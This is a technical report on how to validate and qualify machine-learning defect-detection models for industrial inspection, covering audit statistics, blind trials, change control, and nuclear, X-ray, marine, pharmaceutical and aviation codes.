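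Shops often fill this gap by comparing the model with their inspectors. Suppose ten of 1,000 parts have defects, and the inspectors find eight of them. The model finds the same eight and one that the inspectors missed. Measured against the inspectors' record, the model has a detection rate of 100 percent and one false call. Its real detection rate is 90 percent, and the "false call" is a real defect.

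Ebel and colleagues knowingly accepted this limit when they treated human decisions as correct. They also describe a second model, which suggests whether to repair a damaged blade, leave it or discard it when the repair manual does not cover the damage. It learned from engineers' past decisions, so its score of 88.5 percent measures how closely it matches those decisions. The EPRI trial partly shares this weakness. At the other US plant, where inspectors had repeatedly overlooked flaws, a model with "the same results" as them would have overlooked those flaws too.

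Image collection can introduce the same blind spot. For *Aircraft Skin Machine Learning-Based Defect Detection and Size Estimation in Visual Inspections* (2024), researchers from Cranfield University photographed aircraft in an airline hangar at Luton. Maintenance staff directed the drone pilot to problem areas recorded on the aircraft's damage charts. This was a practical way to find dents, which are hard to see on a painted surface, but the images mostly contain dents that somebody had already found.

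Publication adds a further bias. None of the accounts of systems in use describes a flaw that the model missed in service. Suppose ten shops each inspect ten flawed parts with a system that detects 90 percent of flaws. On average, three or four shops will catch every flaw by luck. If only those shops issue press releases, readers will think the system never misses a flaw.

Two kinds of record would be more informative, and neither needs new parts. When a shop finds a crack, it can check what score the model gave the images from earlier inspections of the same part, provided it has kept the images, scores and model versions. The NTSB did something similar by hand with the thermal images of the United blades. The results arrive late, but they concern real cracks that earlier inspections missed.

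The other method uses two analyses made without knowledge of each other, as in EPRI's trial. Suppose a stronger test confirms 20 flaws that the inspector found and 18 that the model found, with 16 in common. The inspector found 16 of the model's 18, or about 89 percent. If that rate holds for all flaws, there are about 20 / 0.89, or 22.5, flaws in all. The two analyses together found 22, so they missed an estimated half a flaw. Ecologists count animals the same way, by catching and marking them twice. The method assumes independent misses, but both analyses tend to miss difficult flaws, so the true number missed is probably higher.

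### How many accepted parts to re-inspect

Audit re-inspection measures misses directly, and the arithmetic behind the 29-of-29 rule also shows how many parts to re-inspect. Suppose a shop re-inspects 300 randomly chosen accepted parts with a better test and finds no defects. If 1 percent of accepted parts were defective, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 percent. The shop can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of accepted parts are defective.

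For any other rate p, the number of parts it must re-inspect without finding a defect is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3 / p

| Claim about accepted parts, at 95% confidence | Parts to re-inspect with no defect found |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 defective | 299 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

If the audit finds one defect, the shop can still support the first claim, but it needs a sample of 473 parts. The better test must also be much more sensitive than the original inspection. If it finds only half of the defects, the shop needs about 600 clean parts to support the same claim. If it repeats the original inspection with the same model, the audit provides no evidence for the claim.

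An audit of 300 accepted parts that finds no defects is weak evidence about the model when defects are rare. If one part in 1,000 is defective, a model that accepts every part would still pass the audit 74 percent of the time. To show that the model misses fewer than 10 percent of defects, the shop has to show that fewer than about one accepted part in 10,000 is defective. That takes about 30,000 parts with no defects, or 600 working days at 50 parts a day. Even a model that misses only 5 percent of defects would let through an average of about 1.5 defective parts in a sample that size, so it would have only a 22 percent chance of passing.

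Adding parts that scored just below the threshold does little to reduce these numbers, because the shop still needs an equally large random sample of the remaining parts.

A safety claim for critical parts would usually need a rate far below 1 in 10,000, and few shops handle enough parts to demonstrate it by audit. They can get further by measuring the two factors separately:

share of accepted parts with a defect ≈ share of all parts with a defect × share of defects missed

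If a blind trial finds 29 defects out of 29, the shop can say with 95 percent confidence that the system misses fewer than 10 percent of defects. If the shop also examines 2,995 incoming parts with the better test and finds none defective, it can say with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are defective. Multiplying the two bounds gives fewer than 1 in 10,000 incoming parts that are both defective and missed. Confidence in this result is at least 90 percent, because each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. This method needs about a tenth of the parts that a direct audit would take.

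This shortcut depends on the 29 defects being typical of those that occur in service. Only re-inspecting real parts can reveal a type of defect that was missing from the trial, and rarer types take a larger audit to find. If the shop re-inspects 300 accepted parts, it has a 95 percent chance of finding a new type that affects one accepted part in 100, but only a 26 percent chance if it affects one in 1,000.

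## Qualification codes for inspection systems that learn

Records from use rarely show what an inspection system misses, so most of the evidence has to exist before the system goes into use. Qualification codes describe what that evidence should contain. They apply to the whole inspection, including the equipment, the written procedure, the people and any learned model.

The European nuclear industry has a code written for learned models, Recommended Practice 13 (RP13), which ENIQ published in June 2021. Its contributors came from qualification bodies, research institutes and industry. They included Trueflaw, which developed the Ringhals model with EPRI, so a supplier helped write the guidance for its own kind of product.

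### What the inspection company has to justify

The plant operator starts a qualification by specifying the component, the flaws to find, the required detection rate and the largest acceptable sizing error. The inspection company usually develops the procedure and writes the technical justification. The qualification body assesses both, runs any practical trials and issues or refuses a certificate. Under RP13, the inspection company also trains the model, and the qualification body controls a separate set of data for testing it.

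Test pieces can contain only a few of the flaws that might occur. In an ordinary technical justification, the company uses physics to argue that an inspection able to find these flaws would also find the others. For example, if a probe detects a crack tilted 20 degrees from the ideal angle, it should also detect a similar crack tilted 10 degrees. Engineers have no equally reliable way to predict a neural network's response to one flaw from its response to another. ENIQ therefore expects the case for a model to rest more on experiments than on physics, and accepts that a model may need more evidence than human analysts do.

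The company does not have to justify every parameter in the model. According to ENIQ, the justification should include:

- the choice of algorithm, in enough detail to judge how it might fail
- the training data, which should cover the specified flaws, include realistic sound material and have no harmful bias
- any simulated flaws or altered copies in the data
- detection performance with its statistical confidence, and how much it varies when the company trains the model on different data
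- evidence from unseen data that the model has not merely memorised its training examples
- the software version and the way the company manages revisions

ENIQ's names for data sets can mislead. It calls the data that developers use to monitor training "test" data, which machine-learning engineers usually call validation data. Its "qualification" data are what engineers usually call test data. A company can therefore report a high "test" score on data it has already used to choose its model.

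ENIQ sets no minimum number of training images. It suggests training the model on growing amounts of labelled data to see whether its performance levels off. If performance is still climbing when the data run out, the model probably needs more examples.

RP13 avoids ENIQ's general requirement for written decision steps by treating a frozen model like any other software package. That is defensible because the requirement exists to stop results from depending on one expert's experience, and a frozen model applies the same calculation whoever runs it. But written steps also let a reviewer spot a bad rule before the trial, whereas a reviewer has to find a model's bad rules through the mistakes it makes.

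### One blind trial instead of two

ENIQ recommends qualifying a learned system with a single blind trial instead of the usual open trial of the procedure and blind trial of the people, since the operator has less to do. The developers must not know which data the qualification body will use. The body may include flaws smaller than the system is required to find, to see how much margin it has.

The qualification body sets the pass mark. ENIQ gives the example of finding every flaw at or above the required size. A perfect score is stronger evidence when the test includes more flaws. If a system finds 20 out of 20, its detection rate is above about 86 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A system with a true rate of 90 percent would find all 20 about 12 percent of the time.

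A single trial makes it harder to tell whether a miss came from the probe, the procedure or the person reading the data. The qualification body can recover much of this information by recording the raw data, the model's marks and the analyst's verdict separately. At Ringhals, the Swedish qualification body ran open tests as well as blind ones.

Secrecy in blind trials also matters more for a learned system. Under ENIQ's 2026 methodology, teams may not take data from a blind trial off the site and should take particular care with equipment that has an electronic memory. The computer running an image model normally stores the images it receives, and a developer who kept them could use them to train the next version.

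Repeated attempts can weaken even a secret test, because one of several inadequate versions may pass by luck. The qualification body should therefore record failed attempts and take them into account.

### Worst-case flaws for a model

Practical trials normally include worst-case flaws, chosen because they are especially hard to detect. A tight crack at a bad angle returns a weak signal whether a person or a model reads it, so these flaws are still useful for testing models. ENIQ adds that flaw types rare in the training data may also count as worst cases for a model.

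Suppose a company trained a weld model on 2,000 images of pores, 600 of incomplete fusion and 12 of cracks running across the weld. With so few training examples, the cracks would be a worst case for the model even if an inspector could see them easily. A trial of 30 flaws in the same proportions would probably contain no such cracks, so the qualification body has to add them deliberately, and the 29-of-29 rule would require 29 different cracks.

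By this definition, flaws running around the tube were a clear worst case for the reactor-head model that EPRI tested, because its training data contained only artificial examples of them. Real flaws of this kind would be the most informative to include in a blind trial.

This approach works only for flaws that somebody has listed. ENIQ distinguishes specific flaws, which inspectors have already found in similar parts, from postulated flaws, which engineers have reason to expect. If nobody can specify the type or position of the flaws, ENIQ considers qualification impossible. An engineer can therefore qualify an anomaly detector to find listed cracks and pores, but not to find flaws that nobody thought of, which is its main attraction.

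### Whether performance carries over into use

Inspectors perform differently in a trial than in a plant, but ENIQ expects a model's performance to "carry on unaltered in the actual inspection setting". This is true in the narrow sense that a frozen model running on the same software and hardware should give the same image the same score.

But a detection rate also depends on the images. Suppose a model finds 95 percent of cracks in the trial. Later, a fifth of the cracked parts come from a new supplier with a rougher surface, on which the model finds only 70 percent. The overall rate falls to 90 percent, so the share of missed cracks doubles although the model is unchanged. Wang's blade tests showed a similar drop between production batches.

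Elsewhere in RP13, ENIQ says it expects performance to deteriorate on data that the training set did not represent well enough. It allows a company to skip the practical trial only if the model has already worked in similar settings and the company can show that the data reaching the model have not changed.

The general methodology makes the claim safer by requiring limits on "essential parameters", the properties that significantly affect the result. The qualification is valid only within those limits. For a camera system, these parameters could include focus, brightness, surface finish and resolution, which strongly affected the bridge-crack detector of Kompanets and colleagues. For properties that are harder to quantify, such as an alloy's grain pattern, the certificate could name the approved suppliers and processes.

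Analysts may also change, checking every mark carefully during the trial but accepting or dismissing marks by habit two years later. ENIQ states that qualification alone cannot guarantee that operators will perform well in the real inspection, and recommends audits, repeat inspections and avoiding excessive time pressure.

### Using the ENIQ method outside nuclear plants

The 2026 issue of the methodology refers to RP13 in an appendix and its reference list. The main text has no separate rules for learned systems and still gives open trials as the preferred option for procedures. ENIQ describes the methodology as guidance, not a code or standard, and lets national organisations use its recommended practices as they see fit. A company that wants to follow RP13 should therefore agree with its qualification body on the single blind trial before making test pieces.

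ENIQ wrote both documents for operating nuclear plants but considers the principles equally suitable for manufacturing and other industries. In a position paper on parts outside the reactor systems, ENIQ (2025) acknowledged that other industries have rarely used the method because they expect it to be slow and expensive, and proposed matching the effort to the risk. Its case study describes how the Czech Research Centre Rez qualified five non-destructive inspections and one diagnostic method for coal and other fossil-fuel power stations. The paper does not discuss machine learning.

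An engine maker could use the same method for blades. The manufacturer would take over many of the plant operator's duties, and ENIQ allows the qualification body to be part of the company. That body should be independent of production managers, who benefit when inspections are fast and reject few parts. Even an in-house body would add a level of review beyond a single Level III inspector's approval.

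### Software that assists an X-ray inspector

ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (E3327, 2021) covers software that marks or classifies indications in digital X-ray images for a human operator. The guide does not address "learning-based" systems, by which ASTM means systems that keep learning after qualification. A deep-learning model therefore falls within the guide if its developers finish training before qualification and keep every parameter fixed afterwards.

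A model can still fall outside the guide because of how it is used. ASTM excludes software that accepts or rejects parts without human review, and says that such software may need additional tests and controls. If operators look only at images the model flags, the model in effect accepts all the other parts without human review. A factory planning to work this way should not rely on E3327 alone, but RP13 covers this arrangement.

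ASTM starts by measuring the existing inspection, because a factory cannot show that the new process is at least as good without knowing how good the old one was. If an operator will make the final decision in production, the trial should include the operator. The guide then relies mainly on the overall share of known indications that the system finds, and gives the number required for a 95 percent confidence level:

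| Measured detection rate | Indications needed for a lower bound 5 points below | For a lower bound 2 points below | For a lower bound 1 point below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 115 | 461 | 1,484 |
| 95% | 142 | 632 | 2,181 |
| 90% | 202 | 1,027 | 3,786 |

A system that finds 95 percent of 142 indications has shown a rate of at least 90 percent. A POD curve needs fewer flaws, but according to ASTM it assumes that one property, often size, largely determines whether the system finds a flaw. The overall rate is more reliable when there are several types of defect or when contrast matters as much as size. It therefore suits image models, whose misses may have little to do with size. However, a model for turbine disks would also need the curve, because an overall rate does not give a crack size for a damage-tolerance calculation.

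ASTM recommends choosing test images through a failure mode and effects analysis, in which specialists in manufacturing, inspection and the software list the conditions that could cause a wrong result. Its example combines two flaw sizes, two levels of contrast, two positions in the image, two positions on the part and three kinds of background, giving 48 combinations for each type of flaw. Simulated images can cover combinations that rarely occur in production.

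A design of this kind tests conditions that a random sample might miss, but a model can score well overall and still have a serious weakness. If there are 48 combinations with one image each, a model that always misses small, faint pores at the edge of a part against one kind of background can still find 47 of 48 flaws, or 98 percent. Engineers should look at each miss and test that combination again with new flaws.

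If a test image leads developers to change the system, ASTM also requires them to move that image from the qualification set to the training set. They can reuse the remaining images for later requalification. Each round of improvement therefore uses up some of the test flaws, and the factory has to replace them.

### Guidance for ships and standards still in draft

Classification societies set technical rules for ships and check that ships meet them. One of them, Lloyd's Register, has an advisory guidance note on machine learning in non-destructive examination, covering development, validation, use and governance. The note does not replace existing qualification requirements, and qualified people and their organisations remain responsible for the result. According to slides from the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT), Lloyd's Register already requires advanced inspection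 methods to go through a qualification programme that shows "reasonable equivalence" to existing methods. A new method can meet this requirement even if it misses the same flaws as the old one.

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025) covers machine learning on ships in general. It excludes models that form part of a larger system, which seems to leave out a model built into an ultrasonic scanner. An accuracy of 0.90 is acceptable in its sample evaluation report, but accuracy does not measure the size of the cracks a model misses.

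NI692 is more useful for planning for when conditions change. In it, Bureau Veritas asks the operating company to describe the conditions in which the system may work, how it behaves when partly impaired, and when people must take over. A weld camera with a slightly dirty lens, for example, might inspect more slowly and with extra checks, while images below the minimum resolution would go straight to a human reader. Bureau Veritas also asks for logs of the system's actions, checks on input quality, and monitoring of how much operators rely on the model.

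The general standards that Bureau Veritas lists as possible aids include ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks. They could support a qualification, but they were not written to measure how well an inspection finds flaws.

Newer standards work comes closer to covering inspection systems that learn. ASTM's *Revision of E3327/E3327M-21 Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control* (2024), begun in March 2024, is intended to extend E3327 from X-rays to digital data from all test methods. ASTM (2026) also called a meeting in March 2026 to consider a new committee on AI in manufacturing systems. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) revised its proposed standard on the use of AI and machine learning in inspection and took public comments until 19 October 2026.

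Personnel certification has fallen behind. Kinsey, who heads ASNT's certification arm, notes in *Certifying the Human in the Age of the Algorithm* that existing schemes assume the technician is the main interpreter of the data. Kinsey says that arm will certify the people who use AI and leave model validation to standards bodies and developers. A technician may therefore hold a valid ultrasonic certificate without ever having shown that they can recognise a model's mistake. ENIQ's methodology partly addresses this gap, because it lets a qualification body add job-specific tests to a general certificate. One such test could give analysts data in which the model has missed known flaws.

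### Inspecting injectable medicines

Makers of injectable medicines inspect each vial or syringe for particles, cracks and faulty seals. They have long compared machines with human inspectors on a seeded set, which mixes sound containers with ones that have known defects. In a method that Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner introduced around 1980, several inspectors examine the same set many times, and engineers calculate how often they reject each container. Containers that the inspectors reject at least 70 percent of the time form the "reject zone", and the machine passes if it rejects that group at least as often as the inspectors do.

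If the zone contains 40 vials and inspectors reject them 88 percent of the time on average, the machine must also reach 88 percent. This gives the factory a clear baseline, and vials are cheap enough to make and examine repeatedly. But a vial with a faint crack that people reject only three times in ten falls outside the zone, so a machine could pass without ever finding one. Engine makers could borrow the seeded set and the repeated readings, but they would also have to score the flaws that people usually miss. They would need results by crack size too, since matching an average inspector does not establish a safe inspection interval.

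The EU's draft Annex 22 would add a section on AI to its guidance on good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for making medicines. Public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use adaptive or "probabilistic" models, such as large language models, for critical manufacturing tasks. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) worked on the draft with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which is reassessing that exclusion.

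A frozen vial-inspection model would probably remain acceptable even under the strict draft of Annex 22, because the same image always produces the same score. This holds even though the score, which falls between 0 and 1, may look like a probability. The annex had not been adopted by 19 October 2026, when IntuitionLabs updated its *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). Scilife, another vendor, reports that EMA's inspectors aim to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026.

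The codes differ most clearly in what they cover and in how they treat a model that keeps learning:

| Code | What it covers | A model that keeps learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| ENIQ, RP13 | Any inspection method, written for nuclear plants | Outside its scope |
| ASTM, E3327 | Digital X-ray inspection with human review | Outside its scope |
| Bureau Veritas, NI692 | Machine learning on ships, except as part of larger systems | Possible under continuous expert supervision |
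| Draft Annex 22 | Medicines manufacturing | Excluded from critical tasks, under reassessment |

### What a change should trigger

An inspection system with a frozen model still needs change control, because the camera, the parts and the surrounding software can all change. After a technical change, ENIQ lets the qualification body either extend the certificate, if satisfied that the change has not invalidated it, or ask for further tests. Purely editorial corrections don't need this review, provided the company can trace them back to the certified version. ASTM asks for a performance check after maintenance or a change in manufacturing, and for requalification if the change is significant.

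The codes leave most of the detail to the companies involved. The table gives a reasonable starting point, based on what each change can affect:

| Change | What it can affect | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Any decision, including on flaws the old version found | New blind trial, plus a comparison with the old version |
| New decision threshold | Misses and false calls, in opposite directions | Recalculate from stored scores, then confirm on fresh flaws |
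| New camera or lamp | The appearance of every part | Photograph the same cracked and sound parts with old and new equipment; hold a new trial if results differ |
| New supplier or alloy | Surface, background and types of flaw | Check false calls on new sound parts, cut open rejected ones, and test any new flaw type |
| New acceptance limit | Which flaws count as defects | Check detection at the new size |
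| Updated software library or processor | Usually small shifts in scores | Rerun stored images and examine every changed verdict |

Retraining needs the fullest check because the new model can find more cracks overall but miss some that the old one found. Suppose the old model misses 5 of 100 cracks and the new one misses 3 different ones. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to three would occur about 73 percent of the time, so the test does not show that retraining helped. Engineers should also check whether the three newly missed cracks are large or share a type.

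To test a new camera, the company can reuse the cracked parts from the original trial, as long as no developer has trained the model on them. The model has not changed, so any difference in results comes from the images or the way people handle the parts. A new supplier is harder to assess because the old parts cannot represent its metal. Testing defect-free parts from the new supplier can show whether false calls have risen, but not whether the system detects a kind of crack the old supplier never produced.

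Bureau Veritas would also consider reassessment after a significant drop in performance, a new operating environment or new regulations. It requires a new approval when an update affects the conditions it assessed the system for. A company can use such triggers only if it has assigned someone to watch for them. For example, the purchasing department may change casting suppliers without knowing that an inspection certificate depends on the old supplier.

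### Letting a second model learn in parallel

A frozen model cannot learn from the parts it inspects. ENIQ leaves continuous learning outside the scope of RP13, but it outlines a way to use new data. The qualified model, M1, stays frozen and supports the inspection. A second model, M2, learns from the new data, but inspectors cannot use its results. Once M2 has passed its own qualification, it can replace M1.

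To keep M2 from influencing anyone, the factory should run it on stored copies of the images and hide its marks until the inspector has signed the result. It should also reserve some confirmed flaws for testing and never train M2 on them. Some of M2's labels must come from a stronger test, such as CT scanning, so that it does not learn to classify flaws the inspectors missed as sound metal.

Running the models side by side provides evidence about false calls sooner than evidence about detection. If one part in 200 has a confirmed flaw, collecting 29 flaws takes about 5,800 parts. Even then, the sample would include only flaws that another test had found, so M2 still needs a blind trial.

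The company also has to decide in advance what to do if M2 marks a likely crack in a part that M1 and the inspector have accepted. Ignoring the mark would be hard to defend if the part later broke. ENIQ's rule keeps M2 out of the inspection, so the company could review the disagreements afterwards and re-examine those parts with another qualified method before shipping them. Any confirmed crack would be evidence about M1, and ENIQ requires an update to the qualification file when experience on site differs from the qualification results.

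## Aviation rules and development assurance for learned inspection tools

Aviation has no counterpart to RP13, the nuclear code for inspection models. Authorities judge on-board aircraft software mainly by how its developers built it, and inspection equipment on the ground by its calibration and the quality system of the company that uses it. EASA has extended its approach for on-board software to models that learn from data, but only part of that work applies to tools in a factory or repair shop.

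### Why airborne software standards fit a learned model badly

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. RTCA, a US standards body, publishes it, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The standard uses development assurance, meaning planned steps that give confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. Software does not wear out, so any error in it was there from the start. Authorities therefore examine how a team wrote and checked a program instead of estimating its failure rate.

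For software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, DO-178C sets 71 objectives, many of which concern traceability. Engineers state what the software must do, divide this into detailed requirements and write code for each one. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code, to show that the code meets it, and trace the code back to the requirements, to find any code that no requirement calls for.

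Engineers can easily trace a neural network's code to requirements, because it is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds. But the network's parameters, perhaps ten million of them, determine what it reports as a crack, and no requirement explains any single one. DO-178C also covers data files that control a program, but engineers must show that the values in them are correct, and nobody can say what value a given parameter of a crack detector should have.

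Test coverage has the same weakness. Engineers must show that their tests ran every line of code and, at the strictest level, that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A single photograph of a blade could run nearly every line of a network's code, so the coverage report could look complete after a test that revealed almost nothing about the network's ability to detect cracks.

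*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes machine learning as a way to build functions from data instead of coding them from requirements. In April 2021, a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formally stated the problem in a published list of concerns about the gap in current certification (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

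Developers of flight software aim to remove every error they can find, but even a good inspection misses some flaws. Engineers need the a90/95 to set an inspection interval, and a well-documented development process cannot provide it, so they still need a trial on parts with known flaws.

### Learning assurance, from first requirement to daily use

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for its adaptation of development assurance to trained models, which it set out in a concept paper. The second issue of the paper appeared in March 2024. The paper is guidance, not a rule, but EASA can refer to it in certification projects until formal rules exist.

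Ordinary software development is often drawn as a V. Engineers work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests of larger and larger pieces. In learning assurance, the lower part of the V becomes a W. Engineers work down to a trained model, up through its verification, down again to convert it for the computer that will run it, and up again through tests of the converted version.

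MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes a two-year research project for EASA in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet these objectives. One of the project's three test cases was automated visual inspection, in which a model checks aircraft in service for dents and lightning damage. The others were speech recognition for air traffic control and collision avoidance for drones.

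A hypothetical foundry that wants a model to find cracks in X-ray images of cast blades would go through the following steps.

**Operational design domain.** The team describes how the inspector and the model will share the work, then defines the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. For the foundry, this could be two alloys, four bands of wall thickness, three surface finishes and five areas of the blade. With three types of crack, that makes 360 combinations. Werner, Christensen and colleagues, in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point to a lack of further guidance on how to define such a domain, although the later steps depend on it.

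**Data requirements.** The team then specifies what data it needs, how accurate the labels must be and where the images may come from. EASA calls a data set complete if it sufficiently covers the whole domain. The data should also be representative, so that common conditions appear often and rare ones rarely. These aims conflict for rare flaws, because the foundry has to add them deliberately for completeness, which makes the data less representative. One data set can therefore seldom meet both aims.

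Showing 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence in each of the 360 combinations would take 29 cracks per combination, or 10,440 in all. No foundry would make that many, so the team must argue that some combinations are alike, which is difficult with a neural network. Cases that are rare on two or more conditions at once, which EASA calls corner cases, are scarcer still. If 5 percent of blades have an extreme wall thickness and another 5 percent, independently, have an unusual finish, one blade in 400 has both. If one blade in 100 is cracked, only one in 40,000 has both conditions and a crack.

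The MLEAP Consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. None of the academic methods and commercial tools it tried could isolate even some of these factors. The methods helped to organise the assessment, but experts still had to interpret the results. A certificate that describes the training data as representative therefore rests largely on expert judgement.

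Developers train the model and use validation images to choose its settings. They need to record the data version, settings and random starting values so that someone else can repeat the training. EASA also expects training to be stable, so that a slightly different set of training images does not produce a very different model.

**Verification on unseen data.** The team measures performance on a set of test images, which must be independent of the training data under EASA's definition. EASA uses the same names for data sets as machine-learning engineers, but ENIQ does not, so "test data" means different things in aviation and nuclear documents.

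Researchers have tried to predict performance on new images from performance on the training images, using a mathematical limit called a generalisation bound. The simplest one holds with 95 percent confidence:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln K + ln 20) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training images and K is the number of models that training could have produced. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With 10,000 training images, the formula puts the true error at no more than about 3,300 percentage points above the training error, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

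The MLEAP Consortium compared several bounds on its aviation cases. Some gave precise results for moderately sized networks, but the results were inconclusive for deep networks, which include most image models.

A test on unseen images avoids the problem because the developers have already fixed the model, so K is 1. If the model errs on 5 percent of 1,000 independent test images, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 8.9 percent on its true error, however many parameters it has. This is a strong practical reason to keep test parts secret.

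Developers often train a model on large computers and then compress it to run on a portable device. Compression may round each parameter from 32 bits to 8, which shifts the model's scores slightly. A faint crack that scored 0.503 might then score 0.498 and fall below a threshold of 0.5. Under learning assurance, the team therefore verifies the compressed model as well as the original.

The foundry can run the same stored images through both versions and examine every changed verdict. If no verdict changes on 2,995 independent images, it can say with 95 percent confidence that conversion changes fewer than one verdict in 1,000. The images should include many faint cracks, since large cracks and clean metal usually score far from the threshold.

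The team then tests the complete system against its original requirements and has an independent reviewer check the data and training. If too much risk remains, EASA expects an additional layer of protection. For example, the foundry could send blades that score just below the threshold to a CT scanner.

Once the model is in use, monitoring software checks whether images still fall within the operational design domain and how confident the model is. EASA wants users to have instructions for handling the software's warnings. For example, an X-ray taken at the wrong exposure could go to a human reader while a technician finds the cause. Monitoring can detect that conditions have changed, but it doesn't measure how many cracks the model now misses.

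### What a target of 95 percent accuracy leaves open

The target in MLEAP's visual inspection case was to detect "all (most of) the damages (95% accuracy)", but a model can be 95 percent accurate and still miss much of the damage. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show damage, and the model judges 950 correctly. If all 50 errors are misses, it finds damage in only half of the photographs that show it. If all 50 are false calls, it finds all the damage and wrongly flags 5.6 percent of the photographs without damage.

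The MLEAP Consortium questions what 95 percent accuracy means in practice and how the remaining 5 percent of errors are distributed. It reports a large gap between laboratory scores and what industrial users need, and recommends deriving the model's targets from the requirements of the whole system. For an aircraft inspection, the target would be the largest dent or crack the system is allowed to miss, so the POD curve is again the relevant measure.

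The project also compared ways to test robustness, which EASA defines as holding up under difficult or disturbed inputs. Formal methods can prove mathematically that a model has a certain property, for example that changing the brightness of a particular photograph by up to 2 percent will not alter the verdict. Most such proofs are local, so they do not cover other photographs, and they become impractical for large networks. Statistical testing works for larger models but can sample only a small part of all possible images.

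The consortium has less confidence in empirical methods such as field trials, though it would consider them for low-criticality applications. The airlines' comparisons of drones with conventional inspection are empirical methods of this kind, so they would be weak evidence for a model that decides which images people see.

### Which rules reach a tool on the ground

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the industry standard that many people expect to fill the gap, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. At that time the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

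The standard's title has varied between drafts, but its scope has consistently been aeronautical systems and equipment. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as a standard for AI embedded in aerial vehicles and ground equipment. In EU aviation rules, "ground equipment" usually refers to air traffic management equipment, so it probably does not include an X-ray station in a foundry. The standard would probably cover a crack sensor built into a wing, but not a model that reads images of the same wing in a hangar.

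A supplier of inspection software could still follow ED-324 voluntarily. The resulting records of data, training and conversion would help whoever approves the procedure. But a supplier's claim of compliance with ED-324 would not show that an aviation authority had accepted the tool for inspecting parts.

Maintenance rules apply more directly. According to EASA's 2024 concept paper, the EU's continuing-airworthiness regulation, 1321/2014, already covers software tools and test equipment in general terms, and could cover equipment that contains a learned model. The concept paper then considers how much the model does by itself:

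| EASA level | What the AI does | Effect on maintenance rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports a person who decides | No change expected |
| 2 | Takes some decisions or actions under human oversight | Possible within current rules, but they may limit what the system can do |
| 3 | Works with little or no human intervention | Conflicts with current rules and needs major changes |

A person now signs to close each maintenance task, and another explicit human act then releases the aircraft to service. With a Level 3 system, aircraft would instead stay in service until the system found something wrong and withdrew them. EASA expects such a change to require broad international cooperation, because more than a hundred countries register aircraft and oversee their maintenance, while only about a dozen oversee the design of large aeroplanes.

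If an inspector signs for the whole inspection after looking only at the images a model flags, the arrangement could pass as Level 1, but it fits EASA's description of Level 2 better. A signature alone does not show how much a person checked, so a repair shop should classify a tool by who examines the unflagged areas.

The concept paper's section on production and maintenance deals almost entirely with maintenance, so it offers less guidance to a foundry that wants to use a model to inspect new blades than to a repair shop that inspects the same blades later.

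### Training as calibration: EASA's thermal-image example

The concept paper describes one inspection tool in some detail. An inspector warms a composite panel and photographs it with an infrared camera. Water or gaps inside the panel change how heat spreads and appear as patches in the image. A model in the portable device marks these patches and reports the type and severity of the damage. It could also show earlier repairs and the damage size allowed at that spot. The inspector makes the final decision, so EASA classifies the tool as Level 1.

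EASA expects such a tool to make inspections more consistent, especially at night, when much maintenance takes place and attention varies. It also acknowledges that inspectors may check less carefully once they trust the tool, and that a missed flaw can be dangerous where inspections support damage tolerance.

Maintenance rule M.A.608 requires organisations to control and calibrate their tools to an officially recognised standard. For NDT equipment, that usually means using test pieces with artificial defects specified by the aircraft manufacturer. EASA takes the same approach to machine learning. The maintenance organisation trains the model on a data set defined by the manufacturer, which EASA equates with calibrating the equipment, and must then show that the model classifies "all the standard samples" correctly.

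This check would be weak evidence if those samples were also used for training. An ultrasonic technician typically calibrates by adjusting the gain until a known hole gives a signal of a set height. Because the technician adjusts so few settings and physics relates a hole's size to its echo, success on the test piece is some evidence that the method will work on other holes. A network, however, has millions of adjustable parameters and can memorize the test pieces.

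A program could classify every sample in the standard set correctly and still miss every flaw on a real aircraft, by storing each standard image with its correct answer and reporting "sound" for any other image.

ENIQ's RP13 instead calls for a blind trial on data the developers have never seen. The thermal example also does not meet EASA's own definition of test data as independent of training data. The example is an early illustration, not an approved procedure, and a regulator could reasonably ask for more. Still, a repair shop that reads only this example might conclude that checking the training samples is enough.

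If 50 repair shops each train their own model, each model will have its own weaknesses. Even if every model had to pass a blind trial, a few inadequate ones could pass by luck. The shops would not all miss exactly the same flaws, but nobody could examine 50 models as closely as one.

The manufacturer could instead train a single model, freeze it and test it blind on new panels. Each shop would then check its camera, heat source and software daily against the standard samples. If the results changed, the shop would repair the equipment rather than retrain the model.

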